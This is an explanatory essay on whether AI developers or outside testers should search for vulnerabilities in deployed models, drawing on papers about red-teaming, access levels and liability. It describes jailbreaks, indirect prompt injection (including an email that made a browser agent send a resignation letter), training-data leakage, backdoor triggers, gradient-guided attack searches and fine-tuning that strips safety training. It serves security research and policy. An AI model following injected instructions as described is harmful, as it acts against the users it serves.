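# Who Should Find Vulnerabilities in Deployed AI Models: Developers or Outside Testers

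## What is being looked for, and by whom

AI developers deploy their models in chatbots, coding assistants and office software, where anyone with an account can use them. They train the models to refuse certain requests and add filters and limits, because a model that can draft letters to a bank's customers can also draft fraudulent ones. People find ways past these measures. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers or outsiders should look for those ways first. Developers can see inside their own models, while outsiders can usually only send inputs and read the outputs.

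A vulnerability is a repeatable way to make a deployed AI system do what its developer meant to prevent, or reveal what the developer meant to keep private. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts any weakness that someone could exploit to produce undesired effects, including wrong predictions and degraded performance. Under the narrower definition, a chatbot that occasionally gets a date wrong has a defect but not a vulnerability, because the error doesn't give anyone a repeatable method to exploit. Ordinary software has shared catalogues and standards, including CVE, which lists known flaws, CWE, which sorts weaknesses by type, and CVSS, which scores their severity. AI has no widely accepted equivalent, as the same paper notes, so what counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what each developer says it meant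 to prevent.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The best known kind of vulnerability is the jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a message that would trick a pensioner into revealing her bank password, but write it when the user rephrases the request. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests rather than a single one, which makes it more valuable to whoever has it.

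In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but when someone else hijacks an agent, the user is often the victim. An agent is a program that passes a model's output to tools such as a browser or a mailbox and feeds the results back to the model as new input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a model inside an email program. An attacker sends an email with instructions in its text. The model reads the email as part of its work, follows the instructions, and forwards private messages to the attacker or sends the same email to everyone in the contact list. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on through the same channel, with no reliable marker to tell them apart.

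The third kind, leakage, can expose private material that a system handles while it runs, such as a customer's documents, or material from the model's training data. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed training-data leakage in a DeepMind research chatbot. They used a second language model to write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained a phone number. Of the distinct numbers, 479 appeared in the training data, 72 of them exactly once, including real mobile numbers.

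The product around the model can also have ordinary software flaws, such as a mistake in the account system that lets one customer open another customer's conversations. Finding or fixing that mistake requires no knowledge of machine learning. But one kind of flaw can lead to another. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how a conventional code-injection flaw can let an attacker alter what reaches a model and plant instructions there. Conversely, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had to patch a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run arbitrary code.

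The Cursor case comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports from outsiders. Only 48 of the vendors mention AI-specific problems in their policies, and acceptance varies widely by type of problem. All nine policies that name improper access to data accept reports of it, as do ten of the 14 that mention prompt injection, but only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks. Google says it refuses jailbreak reports because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a fair reason when a user coaxes a rude poem out of a chatbot, but a weaker one when the output harms somebody else, as the message to the pensioner would.

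### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. People use the model through a deployed system, in which the operator adds standing instructions that the user does not see, connects the model to documents and tools, ties access to an account, and keeps logs. Safeguards are the parts of this system meant to stop misuse: the training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that judge whether an input or an output is harmful), access controls, and monitoring. Only refusal training is part of the weights, so an operator can change the other safeguards without touching the model.

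A finding about a model may not apply to the product built on it. A tester may get harmful text from the bare model but not from the product, because a classifier cuts the answer off. Or the model may behave exactly as its developer intended while the application gives it access to a customer database that should be off limits. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI testing that most exercises examine a single model in isolation. Such tests cannot reveal failures that arise when the model exchanges data with other systems, such as a search engine or a weather service.

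Often one company develops the model and another rents it and builds a product on it. A flaw in the model may affect the customers of every company that rents it. A researcher who finds a flaw in the product may be unable to tell which company is responsible, or even whose model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward reports of flaws to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they depend on. In their sample, 48% of model providers ran disclosure programmes that covered AI, compared with 17% of the other vendors.

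### How a model differs from ordinary software

A programmer who confirms a bug in conventional software can usually identify the lines of code that cause it. A model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data, not from code that developers write line by line, and this leads to three practical differences.

A chatbot's possible inputs are unlimited because it accepts any text, in any language, over any number of turns. Ordinary programs also take more inputs than anyone can try, but they handle them by explicit rules that a reviewer can read. With a model, the tester can only sample. Perez and colleagues put half a million machine-written questions to their chatbot and got 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then listed the 100 noun phrases in the questions that most reliably marked an offensive reply. An earlier collection of attacks by paid human testers lacked 37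 of them. The machine-written questions had a gap too, since only a small share were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human ones. The two methods therefore tested somewhat different kinds of input.

Failures also depend on chance, because a model usually picks each next word by a weighted draw. The same input can produce a failure on one attempt and not on the next. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. That makes the attack usable for a patient attacker, but a tester who makes the same hundred attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success, and if she does see one, she may be unable to reproduce it on demand. Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample, including Meta, exclude AI reports for lack of reproducibility. "Repeatable" in the definition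 of a vulnerability therefore has to mean repeatable at some rate, not every time.

The third difference is how flaws are repaired. A developer cannot fix a model by correcting a faulty line of code, but can retrain it or add a classifier to screen its inputs or outputs. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times. A developer could delete it before training the next version, or block its telltale phrases in the meantime. Neither remedy is complete. Vassilev and colleagues warn that classifiers are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. One reason OpenAI has given for keeping such problems out of its bounty programme is that they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

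Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view that the mechanism hardly matters. On this view, a command that exposes customer data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and nobody has made conventional computers fully secure either. That seems right for leaks and for flaws in the surrounding product, and the existing routines of reporting and patching carry over to them fairly well. The view fits jailbreaks less well, because the flaw is a tendency of the model and a fix may only make the failure rarer.

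### Five jobs

Finding a vulnerability helps only once someone acts on it. Discussions of who should "find" vulnerabilities tend to conflate five jobs: searching, fixing, checking the fix, judging severity, and paying or answering for the harm.

The search for vulnerabilities is often called red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The term comes from American war games, in which a red team played the blue team's enemy, and it was used in computer security before AI. Its meaning has become looser along the way, and participants in the workshop held by CSET agreed that no best practices for it exist yet. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but can never prove that there are none, and it finds only what someone thought to look for. In a separate survey of testing tools, CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault.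 The bank will learn about its locks if it gives them lockpicks, and about its staff if it gives them personnel files.

Red-teaming measures security but does not improve it. Fixing the vulnerabilities is a separate job that falls mostly to the developer, because outsiders cannot retrain a model without its weights. A company that builds on another developer's model can do a little, for example by limiting what the model can read or which tools it can use.

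Whoever checks the fix has to do more than rerun the old attack, because a defence is only as good as its performance against attacks its designers did not foresee. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very strong until someone seriously tries to break them. They want the researchers who propose a defence to make that attempt themselves, but concede that this often does not happen because the work is slow and difficult.

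Somebody must also decide how serious each finding is, since no developer can fix everything at once. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, and Google weighs a flaw's impact against its probability. Without a common scale, the reporter and the company can rate the same flaw quite differently. People who report bugs in conventional software already regularly complain about disputes over severity.

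Paying can mean rewarding whoever finds a flaw or being liable to the people it has hurt. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Of these, 20 pay on the same scale as for any other flaw, nine pay more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. On liability, CSET presents the argument that developers who are liable for harm will test more thoroughly, but notes that it depends on several assumptions and that harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify.

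The five jobs do not all have to go to one party. An outsider can search, the developer can fix, and a third body can check. One could also hold that developers should pay for all of the work but do very little of the searching.

### The parties

The developer's own red team tests models before and after release. Contractors do similar work for a fee, on terms the developer sets. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the public and build tools that other testers use. Independent researchers, many of them at universities, choose their own targets and generally want to publish. Bounty hunters look for flaws in return for rewards. Of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 40% run a bounty programme, ten of them in private for invited researchers, while 36% have no public reporting channel. Customers find vulnerabilities while using a product,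 and they know best how they use it.

An outside tester is anyone who looks for vulnerabilities in good faith and is not an employee of the developer, whether paid, invited or neither. Attackers use many of the same methods, but without permission, and they don't report what they find to the developer.

These parties look for different things. A company selling a product may care most about false answers and banned content, CSET notes, whereas national security concerns drove the early tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

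### An early statement of the dispute

Perez and colleagues published their paper in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. They had shown that one language model could attack another at great speed, and they saw that outsiders could turn the same technique on commercial products. Their closing discussion therefore weighs the company's internal red team against its external adversaries. The adversaries have at least three advantages:

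- They need only one attack to succeed, while the defenders must guard against all of them.
- They may find a class of harm that the internal team did not expect.
- They can reuse attacks that worked on other models.

The internal red team has four:

- It can test without the rate limits that slow down outside users.
- It has fuller access to the model and its training data.
- It knows more about how the company built the model, and so where to look.
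- It can search first, and fix what it finds before anyone else arrives.

The first list describes attackers. It mentions outside testers only in a remark that a company can lift its rate limits for external red teams that want to help. A good-faith outsider with an ordinary account is as removed from the company's assumptions as an attacker is, but has none of the four internal advantages unless the developer provides some of them.

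## What each level of access lets a tester do

There are several degrees of access between an ordinary account and a developer's full view of its own model. Much of the vocabulary for them comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box. The paper is about audits, which are structured evaluations meant to identify a system's risks. Audits are broader than searches for vulnerabilities but use many of the same tests.

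### The four levels

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and studies the outputs. She can run a fixed set of test questions, write attacks by hand, or let a program vary an attack and keep the variants that work better. She can also try a transfer attack, which is an attack developed on another model whose internals she can see and then used on this one.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. A common example is output probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the API returns them, the tester can see that rewording a request has made a forbidden answer more likely, even though the model still refuses. Other grey-box arrangements reveal some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output.

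White-box access gives a tester the model's weights, activations, and gradients, which measure how a result responds to small changes. She can use the gradients to guide a search for attacks and read the activations for signs of what the model represents about a conversation. She can also alter the activations directly to find internal states in which the model misbehaves, even before she knows of an input that produces them. And she can fine-tune the model, continuing its training on her own examples, to test whether it still has an ability that refusal training seemed to remove. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

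A developer can allow these tests without handing over the weights by running the tester's procedures on its own servers and returning the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. In their scheme, it permits every white-box test and prevents the tester only from copying the model.

Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including training data, code, documents, settings and internal test results. It is separate from the other three levels, so a tester can have all the model's weights and still lack it. The DeepMind team could trace its chatbot's offensive joke to the training data only because it had the data. Outsiders have done similar work with public datasets, and Casper and colleagues point to two studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. An outsider can also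 use internal test results to see what the developer has already tried and focus on something else.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. When they wrote, all publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had been black-box. Some in the industry wanted audits to stay black-box. When lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

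The argument against this view is that a tester can only sample a model's inputs, and the inputs that reveal some failures are very hard to guess. The clearest case is a backdoor, where someone plants a trigger phrase during training and the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could send queries for years without typing it, so failing to find a backdoor doesn't rule one out.

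Access to a model's internal activations gives a tester evidence that queries alone do not. An auditor might worry that a chatbot slants its answers toward the politics of conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, she can only collect pairs of answers and compare them. With the activations, she can train a classifier to tell which politics the user has professed. If no classifier can do it, the model has probably not kept the information it would need to slant its answers. This inference is only as good as the classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

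Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. When a request for a phishing letter fails, the user sees a refusal whether the model declined to write the letter or wrote it and a filter blocked it. In the second case, a single gap in the filter is enough for the letter to get through, and a tester who could examine the filter separately would know where to attack.

Test results can also mislead. They depend on the inputs the tester chose, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached those decisions. A weak audit can therefore do harm by giving the public and regulators unwarranted confidence.

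Casper and colleagues add that black-box findings give little guidance on repair. A developer can train the model on the failing examples, but this may leave the cause in place. The objection is fair for an audit that has to stand on its own, but it matters less for deciding who should search, since an outsider can report the failing input and the developer, who has the weights, can diagnose the cause.

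The paper by Casper and colleagues surveys other people's experiments, and its strongest evidence comes from image recognition, where attackers can adjust pixels smoothly and gradient-based attacks dominate. The evidence was weaker for language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, described white-box attacks on them as much slower and less reliable than attacks on image models, and not significantly better than black-box attacks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods compete well and that people, or programs guided by people, wrote some of the most effective attacks.

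Their claim about language models rests more on the variety of failures that white-box searches find. These searches find apparently nonsensical strings that break a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think to type, so an audit without such searches would probably miss a class of failures. They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, began as white-box attacks on open models. That example supports both sides, because gradients proved useful but outsiders benefited from them without any inside access to the model they were attacking. Experiments that compare testers at different levels of access on the same model are better evidence than either kind of anecdote.

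### What a gradient saves

A search for attacks needs a score. Let *L*, the loss, be a number that is high when the model is far from giving the forbidden answer and low when it is close. Let *x* be the input, written as a list of numbers. The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) is a second list, of the same length, which records how fast *L* rises or falls as each number in *x* increases. For a small change δ to the input,

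*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + ∇*L*(*x*) · δ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Once the tester has the gradient, she can estimate the effect of any small change with this bit of arithmetic and needn't run the model again.

The gradient itself takes little computation. A forward pass runs the model from input to output. A backward pass goes through the same calculation in reverse and works out how much each step contributed to the result. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, getting the full gradient of a single score this way takes less than six times as much computation as getting the score once, and typically two to three times as much, no matter how many numbers the input contains. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to store intermediate results from the forward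 pass.

Text complicates this because a tester can't change a word slightly, only replace it. But a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the tester can take the gradient with respect to those numbers. If *e*(*c*) is the embedding of the current token and *e*(*v*) is that of a possible replacement, the replacement should change *L* by roughly (*e*(*v*) − *e*(*c*)) · ∇*L*, with the gradient taken at that position.

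*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search program tested on GPT-2, a small open model. The program looks for a prompt and an output that together match a description, such as a harmless-looking prompt about a celebrity that the model completes with an insult. It changes one token at a time. Scoring every possible replacement exactly would take one forward pass for each token in the vocabulary, so the program uses gradients to rank them all at once, runs the model only on the highest-ranked few, and keeps the best one. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. These prompts often caused similar failures in GPT-3, a later and much larger model.

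A rough example shows how much time a tester can save by having the model's weights. With a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 20 × 50,000, or one million, ways to replace a single token. If an API accepts 1,000 requests a minute, trying every replacement takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. A tester with the weights can estimate the effect of all one million replacements from one forward and one backward pass. Replacing one token is rarely enough, and if the search takes a hundred rounds, the API tester needs almost ten weeks.

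The real advantage is smaller than a million to one, because the formula holds for small changes and swapping one word for another is a large change. Jones and colleagues note that the estimate gets worse with distance, and they average gradients taken at several random tokens to steady it. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes two well-known earlier methods that compensate by testing large batches of candidates, and proposes searching only among tokens whose embeddings are close to that of the current one. The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models react to altered text, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each position. If a tester re-runs the model on, say, the 500 best candidates in each round, the exhaustive search still takes about 2,000 times as many runs, a million compared with about 500.

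A sensible tester without gradients would sample some of the million replacements rather than try them all, or ask a person or another language model to suggest promising ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking language models has made little progress, observes that many successful attacks depend on giving the model a persona to play, leading it on over many turns, or using the tricks of a con artist, all of which are hard to optimise automatically. Automatic optimisation tends to produce gibberish. For attacks that rely on persuasion, then, a tester with only an API loses much less than the arithmetic suggests.

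In another respect, the calculation underestimates her work, because it assumes that each query returns the value of *L*, which a text-only API doesn't provide. Suppose that one replacement raises the chance of a forbidden answer from 0.1% to 0.5%. A tester who can read probabilities sees the fivefold increase immediately, but one who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both before and after the change. To notice any difference, she would have to send each version about a thousand times and compare about one success with five, a difference that could still be luck. Testing all million replacements that thoroughly, at 1,000 requests a minute, would take nearly two years.

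### What the levels leave out

Two testers with black-box access can still be in very different positions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore separate the depth of access to a model from the information that comes with it and the time allowed. They don't think one can simply replace another. For instance, a backdoor is very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has the full training data.

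The number of requests a tester can make matters because whether an attack works depends on chance. A tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works once in 10,000 attempts. That takes half an hour at 1,000 requests a minute, but about 300 days at 100 requests a day. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on commercial products may keep outsiders from getting statistically meaningful results.

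How much time testers get before release determines whether the developer can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with each of two models Anthropic released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers mostly reuse existing tools and have little chance to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. But longer testing periods can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the version tested may differ from the one customers get.

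A tester may also work with the safeguards on or off. Safeguards-off access can mean a model without refusal training, a product with its classifiers disabled, or both. It lets her measure what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, while testing with them on measures how hard they are to get past. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the production version and the low-safeguard version as separate kinds of access. Both can be black-box, meaning the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

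Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which outside testers may not get to read in full. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the reasoning can show whether it lacked the knowledge or held back. Charnock and colleagues count access to this reasoning as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Papers also classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper says it requires white-box or de facto white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for testers who can also change the training loss. Casper co-wrote all three papers, so these differences don't reflect a split between separate groups of researchers. Because the labels are loose, a test report that gives only the label leaves out what readers most need to know, which is what the testers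 could see and do. Casper and colleagues asked auditors in 2024 to disclose their access and methods for much the same reason.

The levels of access don't cover whether a tester has permission. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that researchers can attack public-facing systems without special access, but warns that they risk legal claims for breach of contract or for getting around terms of service. An invited tester can send ten thousand attacks from her account, while an uninvited tester with the same API may have to stop after a handful, or the developer may close her account.

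### Hard cases

For closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, the developer has white-box access and outside testers have only an API, roughly speaking. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on such models. This division does not hold for other models.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, compute its gradients, read its activations and fine-tune it, with no rate limit and no account for the developer to suspend. Outside testers can then have the same access to the model itself as the developer, and collectively they may have more people and time. They still lack the training data and internal test results unless the developer publishes those too. Attackers get the same access, and the developer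 can't recall the copies when somebody finds a flaw.

A fine-tuning API gives outsiders one power that Casper and colleagues class as white-box. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 by sending training examples, then use the altered model without seeing its weights. If any customer can fine-tune a model, the possibility of removing its refusal training this way is a vulnerability in the deployed product, and a tester who can only send queries cannot check for it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, recommends that outside evaluators get fine-tuning access wherever users have it.

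A company that builds a product on a rented model has outside-the-box knowledge of that product, because it set up everything around the model, but it may reach the model through the same kind of API as any other customer. The model's developer has full access to the weights but may not know what the product connects them to. When a planted email makes an office assistant forward private messages, part of the cause lies in the model and part in the permissions the product gave it, and neither company alone can examine both. A company could count as a developer without having access to the weights, since Brundage and colleagues also apply "frontier AI developer" to companies that significantly extend a leading model's abilities, for instance by building the software that lets it act as an agent.

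An attacker who has stolen the weights has white-box access. He can run the model on his own machines without the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring, and he can fine-tune away the refusal training. NTIA quotes a comment from an organisation called ARC, which argued that auditors need resources to simulate this access. NTIA's own position is that the access a tester needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully, but they tell a tester very little about what a thief could do, because an ordinary API has safeguards that the thief can avoid.

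## The argument that developers should do the searching

A developer already has the access that outside testers must ask for, so the simplest rule would leave the searching to the developer. The case for this rule is that the developer can see inside the model, it can search before release, and only it can retrain the model. It also has more computing power than most outsiders and no rate limits. The final reason is that the developer created the risk and profits from it, so it should pay for the search.

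### OpenAI's internal attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents much of this case from a developer's perspective. Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can act as an agent, reading pages, clicking and typing for the user. Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it, in an email, a calendar invitation or a web page, can attempt an indirect prompt injection.

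OpenAI trained a language model to write such attacks using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The attacking model drafts an attack and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before finalizing the attack. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, and says that access to it gives its internal attacker an "asymmetric advantage".

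In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users. It also reports that the attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

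OpenAI gives no success rates, number of attacks or costs, so outsiders can't judge how much its inside access contributed. The human testers and outside reporters also may not have put in a comparable effort. In the long term, OpenAI wants to take full advantage of its white-box access, knowledge of its own defences and computing power. But the attacker it describes relies on the agent's reasoning and many simulated runs, and OpenAI doesn't mention using gradients or activations. An outside tester could run a similar search if OpenAI let her read the reasoning and raised her rate limit. OpenAI doesn't argue that outsiders should stop looking for vulnerabilities.

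### Does seeing inside set an upper bound?

Anyone with a model's weights can also send it ordinary inputs, so a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can and more. Let *B* be the set of attacks possible with black-box access and *W* the set possible with white-box access. Every attack in *B* is also in *W*, so

worst(*B*) ≤ worst(*W*)

where "worst" means the harm done by the most damaging attack in the set. A developer that knew worst(*W*) would have a ceiling on what any attacker with less access could achieve. On this reasoning, internal tests should bound the danger from outside.

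But no developer knows worst(*W*). Its red team learns only the harm done by the worst attack it found. That harm and worst(*B*) are both at most worst(*W*), but either could be the larger. A team with the weights might find an attack that works 5% of the time, while somebody with a free account finds a role-play that works 40% of the time. The first step can also fail if the team tests the bare model and attackers use it in a product connected to a mailbox.

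A better reason to search with full access comes from cryptography. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs published two papers on military ciphers in 1883, security engineers have warned against "security by obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know how a system works. The usual rule is to assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret keys. This rule suits AI models because thieves may copy the weights and transfer attacks need little knowledge of the target. A developer that follows it tests its model against an attacker who has the weights, and its own staff are the obvious people to play the attacker.

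If the developer's testers find a flaw, it is real, though outsiders might not be able to find it today. The model may still have flaws when the testers find none, and that result is more reassuring the better the testers are. The developer could measure their skill by planting a few flaws and counting how many they catch. It would take experiments to determine whether white-box methods beat black-box ones on language models at all.

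### The head start

Perez and colleagues thought searching first was perhaps the most important of the internal team's four advantages. OpenAI says it was building defences against prompt injection long before it launched Atlas in October 2025. By 23 October, Fortune (2025) had reported that several social media users had demonstrated prompt injections against the browser. The update that followed the internal attacker's discoveries came in December, so part of OpenAI's own search also produced results only after release.

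This limits the value of the head start, because the search has to continue for as long as people use the product, and after launch attackers are searching too. It doesn't show that the earlier search was careless, since an agent can encounter hostile text in more places than anyone could test before launch.

Commercial pressure can also shorten the head start. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained why software companies so often released insecure products. In markets where people want the product that everyone else uses, the first company to attract a large following may keep it. Anderson concluded that a policy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is then perfectly rational. An AI developer that believes it is in such a market has a reason to cut testing short, even though no one else could have tested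 for longer.

A developer can also invite outsiders to test a model before release, as Anthropic has done. The developer's earlier access is therefore a reason to test early, but it doesn't determine who should do the testing.

### Only the developer can retrain the model

OpenAI argues that it can work faster by doing both the search and the repair itself. When its internal attacker finds a new class of attack, the company can immediately train the agent against it. The company can also use records of successful attacks to see where to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

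Still, the person who finds a vulnerability doesn't have to be the one who fixes it. OpenAI says it can also take techniques it sees real attackers using, reproduce them internally and feed them into the same process. A good-faith tester's report could be used the same way. The developer's own attacking model could then generate far more variations on the reported attack than the tester could ever produce.

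Developers are also not responsible for every repair. In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) listed the points at which someone could interfere with a deployed machine-learning system and assigned each to a profession: altered inputs to software developers, communication channels to network security staff and model structure to data scientists. The list doesn't transfer directly to chatbots because they mainly considered small disturbances to a model's input, such as noise in an image. But responsibility for Atlas is also split. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions, and only users can take these steps.

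Gupta and Dasgupta also note that a developer has to retrain its model whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack, and that updating every deployed copy is hard. OpenAI could replace the Atlas agent for everyone because it runs the service. The developer of an open-weight model can't replace every copy, but anyone with the weights can retrain their own copy to repair it.

### Computing power

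A developer can run as many tests as its computers allow, while outside testers face rate limits. The developer sets those limits, so part of its advantage is artificial. A more basic objection is that even a huge search might miss the flaw that an attacker finds.

Anderson illustrates the problem with Paddy, a member of the Irish Republican Army who wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian, an army security officer who wants to find the flaws first. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

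Brian has ten thousand times Paddy's resources and can see inside the system. After a year, he has found about 10,000 bugs and Paddy has found about one. Brian's 10,000 are only 1% of the million, so the chance that they include Paddy's bug is about 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high for his assumptions.)

The result depends on the assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find. If a tester comes across a particular bug once in *T* hours on average, the chance of finding it within *t* hours is

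1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*)

For a bug with *T* = 1 billion, Brian's 10 million hours give him about a 1% chance of finding it. For an easier bug with *T* = 1 million, his chance is more than 99.99%, while Paddy's 1,000 hours give him only a 0.1% chance. A large internal search is therefore very good at clearing out the easier flaws. This makes attacks take more effort, which is about all OpenAI claims for its own search. But many rare flaws can remain, and a developer whose product has millions of users faces many attackers like Paddy at once.

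One of the ways out of this trap that Anderson discusses is a repair that may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable code, prevents a common type of error. OpenAI hopes to do something similar by training its agent to ignore malicious instructions in general. If that works, the developer needs to find only enough examples of each class of attack, rather than every attack. However, OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

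Developers can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly. Requiring the agent to ask before it sends an email or buys something helps do this, because the developer can concentrate on making that check reliable. OpenAI has designed its agents to ask before some actions of this kind. But each additional question makes the agent less convenient, and Anderson observed that companies tend to avoid security measures that make their products harder to use or build on.

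### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The remaining premise is about fairness and cost. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should focus less on who was at fault in an accident. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted liability to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to keep down the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. He also counted the cost of spreading losses and running the legal system.

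Suppose a developer could find and repair a flaw in its email assistant for $500,000. If 10,000 client companies each had to spend $1,000 to protect themselves against the flaw instead, the total would be $10 million. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, and if it has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to spend the $500,000.

Anderson concluded that computer security problems generally follow when the party that could protect a system isn't the party that suffers when it fails. For example, when a customer in the United States disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security, because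 they spent the money more effectively.

The developer isn't always the cheapest cost avoider, though. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm that breaks securities law while using a general-purpose model was probably better placed to prevent the violation than the model's provider. Expecting a model developer to test for every rule that every customer must follow would be odd. The law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

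Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, show that Calabresi's idea combines several questions: who can reduce the risk most cheaply, who can most easily do less of the risky activity, and who can best absorb a loss. With an AI agent, the answers could be three different parties: the developer that can retrain the model, the company that can do without connecting it to a mailbox, and an insurer. Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing a loss between parties who were all careful can work better than putting it all on one of them, for example when the parties are similarly able to avoid the risk.

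Calabresi's principle determines who should pay for the harm, not whose staff should search for the flaw. A developer that has to pay for the harm will want the flaw found as cheaply as possible. If an outsider can find it for $50,000 and the developer's own team would need $500,000, the developer should pay the outsider.

### A search that is worth making and doesn't happen

The main objection to leaving the search to developers is that they may not search enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The developer would bear $2 million through lost customers and legal claims, and other people would bear the rest. Finding the flaw costs $500,000, which is less than the total expected harm of $1 million but more than the developer's expected share of $200,000, so the developer has a financial reason not to search.

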